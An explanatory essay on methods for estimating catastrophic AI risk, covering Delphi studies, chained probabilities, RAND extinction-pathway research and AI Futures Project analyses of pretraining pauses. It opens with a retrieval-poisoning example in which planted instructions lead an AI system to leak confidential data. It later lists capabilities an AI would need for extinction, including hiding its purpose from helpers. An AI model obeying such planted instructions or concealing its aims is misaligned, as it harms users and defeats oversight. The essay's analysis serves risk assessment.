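In one example, an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions among the outside documents that an AI system collects and stores. Later the system retrieves the document while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to someone who shouldn't have it. Testers can check each link in this chain by asking whether outsiders can add documents, whether the system obeys instructions inside them, and whether it can send data out without approval. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) criticizes most accounts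 of human extinction from AI for lacking such step-by-step chains.

Wisakanto and her co-authors chose to cover many dangers in less depth. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They warn that a single overall figure hides the differences between risks, so assessors can also report results by category. When they described the workbook, it was an early version that users had only begun to test.

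### Who supplies the numbers

AI assessors have to rely on judgment much more than reactor engineers, who can often look up how frequently a valve sticks. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that AI assessors work in teams. If the members' estimates differ widely, they compare their reasons in a process adapted from the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, learn what the others said and then revise their answers.

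RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In an early experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360. The estimates had converged, but nobody could check whether they had become more accurate.

Delphi studies now supply some of the broadest expert judgments on AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 risks over three rounds. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts which measures would most reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Such studies are a good way to learn what experts think, but experts who have read the same papers may share the same mistakes.

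### Multiplying five steps

Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen: a developer trains a system that could do enormous harm, the system tends to act against its instructions, tests miss this tendency, the safeguards fail, and nobody stops the system in time. If each step has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33 percent. At 90 percent per step it is 59 percent, and at 60 percent it is 8 percent. Two assessors who disagree about whether each step is 60 or 90 percent likely may think their views are fairly similar, but their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by a factor of more than seven.

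Caution can have the same effect. Wisakanto and her co-authors want teams to use the highest reasonable estimates to avoid understating a risk. If a team's best guess for each of five steps is 60 percent but it enters 80 percent to be careful, the overall probability rises from 8 to 33 percent. Carl Kaysen made the same objection to Robert McNamara's pessimistic case for more missiles. Assessors can avoid this problem by multiplying their best guesses and showing the cautious result separately.

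Dependence between the steps changes the result again. Suppose half of all developers are careless, with a 90 percent chance of each step going wrong, and half are careful, with a 30 percent chance. An assessor who takes one step at a time will correctly put each at 60 percent and multiply to get 8 percent. But the chance that all five steps go wrong is 59 percent for a careless developer and about 0.2 percent for a careful one, which averages to 30 percent. The assessor's estimate is just over a quarter of the true figure.

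### What nobody has measured

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review of the field, sorts the unsolved problems into three kinds: those where scientists don't agree on the answer, those where AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, and those where everyone agrees on what to do but organizations do it badly or not at all. Most existing standards for AI risk were written for systems that do one narrow job.

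Quantitative AI risk models have a large gap in their coverage of misuse. Most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and the methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. A system's capabilities depend on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what other software it works with, so the developer may never see the dangerous combination. The total risk estimate in effect gives a probability of zero to any scenario that nobody listed.

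The first of the five steps is also hard to measure. If testers get a model to do something dangerous, they know it can, but if they fail, they may not have tried the right approach. A test therefore gives a minimum for the model's abilities but no maximum.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that an area may have few open problems on their list because researchers understand it too poorly to say what is wrong. A risk report card entry could also be short for this reason.

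### RAND's studies of catastrophic risk

RAND researchers have been reluctant to quantify the risk of AI catastrophe. In 2022 Congress required the government to assess global catastrophic risks, and RAND did the analysis. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covered AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Its 19 authors included specialists in nuclear strategy, biological weapons, climate and decision-making under uncertainty.

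Willis and colleagues assessed the hazards one by one and then compared them, without calculating a combined probability. Geologists can use craters and ash deposits to estimate how often asteroids strike and supervolcanoes erupt. No such record exists for AI, and Willis and colleagues discussed it largely in words, partly as something that could worsen other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Listing an estimate based on thousands of years of eruptions beside a guess about future software would have made the two look equally reliable.

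Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon also wrote a narrower RAND study with Michael Vermeer in 2025, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They started from human extinction and worked backward to what an AI system would have to do to cause it with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They combined knowledge of AI with physics, biology and climate science. They judged nuclear war very unlikely to kill everyone, even if all the world's warheads were used. They could not rule out extinction through disease or climate change, though both routes would be extremely difficult. For example, a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave about 800,000 alive.

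The study identified four things an AI system would need: the aim of causing extinction, control of important physical systems, the ability to get human help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep running without people. Vermeer and his co-authors did not estimate how likely any of this was, because that depends on what future AI systems will be able to do and how people would respond.

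The study's list is useful because officials can watch for each of the four items. But its criterion, extinction, was very strict. A disease that killed seven billion people would count as a failure for the AI system, so a reader interested in catastrophe in general could find the study more reassuring than it should be. Officials deciding how much to spend on prevention also still need some idea of the odds.

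### Six weeks of delay, or two to three days

Other risk models compare policies, which is closer to what RAND did in the 1950s. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next AI model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" for such a close race.

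The next day the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its own estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). It estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thought the true figure was slightly higher.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a model with three stages. AI systems first take over all the coding at an AI company, then learn to choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researchers, and finally improve themselves without human help. In most simulations, the majority of progress comes from better software rather than more computing power.

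The estimated delay is short because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving software while pretraining is paused. Two to three days is 5 to 7 percent of six weeks, so the estimate implies that the company loses only that share of the progress it would otherwise have made. If it lost a quarter of that progress, the delay would be ten or eleven days. The estimate also covers only Anthropic. If a rival was going to reach the same capabilities first, Anthropic's pause would not change when those capabilities first appeared.

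A rule that applies to every new model has more effect. Amodei also said that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result checks Lifland's calculations but not the assumptions behind them.

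### How the model compares with good systems analysis

The AI Futures Project states its assumptions more openly than RAND could when its work was secret. Anyone can change the inputs on its website and see how the results change. The group says only some of the values come from data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses".

Outsiders have made use of this openness. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa of METR, an organization that tests AI systems, counted 33 inputs. He found that one of them, which controls whether progress on longer and longer tasks speeds up, could move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa built a version with eight inputs and deliberately made several assumptions that slow progress, such as that AI never takes over quite all of the research. Even so, more than 99 percent of AI research was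 automated by about 2032 in the median simulation.

This resembles the test that Herman Kahn and Irwin Mann recommended at RAND, in which analysts choose assumptions that hurt their own conclusion. Kwa acknowledged that another of his choices, about how computing power and labor combine, makes projected progress faster, so the test was not as strict as it could have been. Which assumptions hurt a conclusion also depends on what someone is trying to show. A company that says its model is safe should use high estimates of the risk, while a campaigner for restrictions should check whether the argument still holds with low ones.

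The forecasters use their own judgment to adjust the model's results. In December 2025 the model's median date for automated coding, with Lifland's inputs, was late 2030. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. Within about three months his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his forecast earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Hitch's analysts used integrative judgment to decide what to put into a study, and these forecasters also use it to decide how much to trust the result.

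The comparison of policies can still be useful if the predicted date is wrong by several years. If the model's assumptions about coding are too optimistic, the error may affect the forecasts both with and without a pause, and much of it will then cancel out. An error about how much progress depends on pretraining will not cancel, because pretraining is what the pause changes. Wohlstetter's team could trust its main recommendation because ground refueling was cheapest at every level of Soviet attack. The AI Futures Project could make a similar check by reporting how often each policy causes the longest delay across its simulations.

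### Delays, thresholds and the higher goal

Even an accurate count of the days by which Anthropic's pause delays dangerous capabilities would measure only part of what the pause was for. Amodei said its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. If six weeks of work prevents a theft, the pause could be well worth it even though it delays dangerous capabilities by only three days. Ranking policies by days of delay alone would be suboptimization, much like judging convoys by the ships they lose and ignoring the cargo they deliver.

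Members of the AI Futures Project do check whether delay serves the higher goal. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid stage of progress by a year, but say that a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the time to set up a more lasting policy. The group favors a much longer slowdown than Anthropic does, so its finding that Anthropic's pause achieves little also suits its own case, while Anthropic has an interest in the opposite finding.

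Limits on what AI systems may do are even easier to confuse with the goal. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea as one measure among several but point out that companies could get around such limits. For instance, a model that had never learned the letter Z would predict ordinary text worse but could still be extremely capable. Pachocki himself lists the weak connection between perplexity and tests of specific dangers as a problem.

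Benchmark scores can also overstate a model's safety. Wisakanto and her co-authors note that many safety benchmarks largely measure general ability, so a developer could raise its safety score by training a more powerful model, which might be more dangerous. A rule that requires stronger safeguards once tests reveal a dangerous ability gives the developer a reason not to look very hard, because it doesn't have to strengthen safeguards if its testers miss the ability. Regulators could reduce that incentive by having outside testers search for the ability and by requiring the safeguards unless the developer can show good evidence that the model lacks it.
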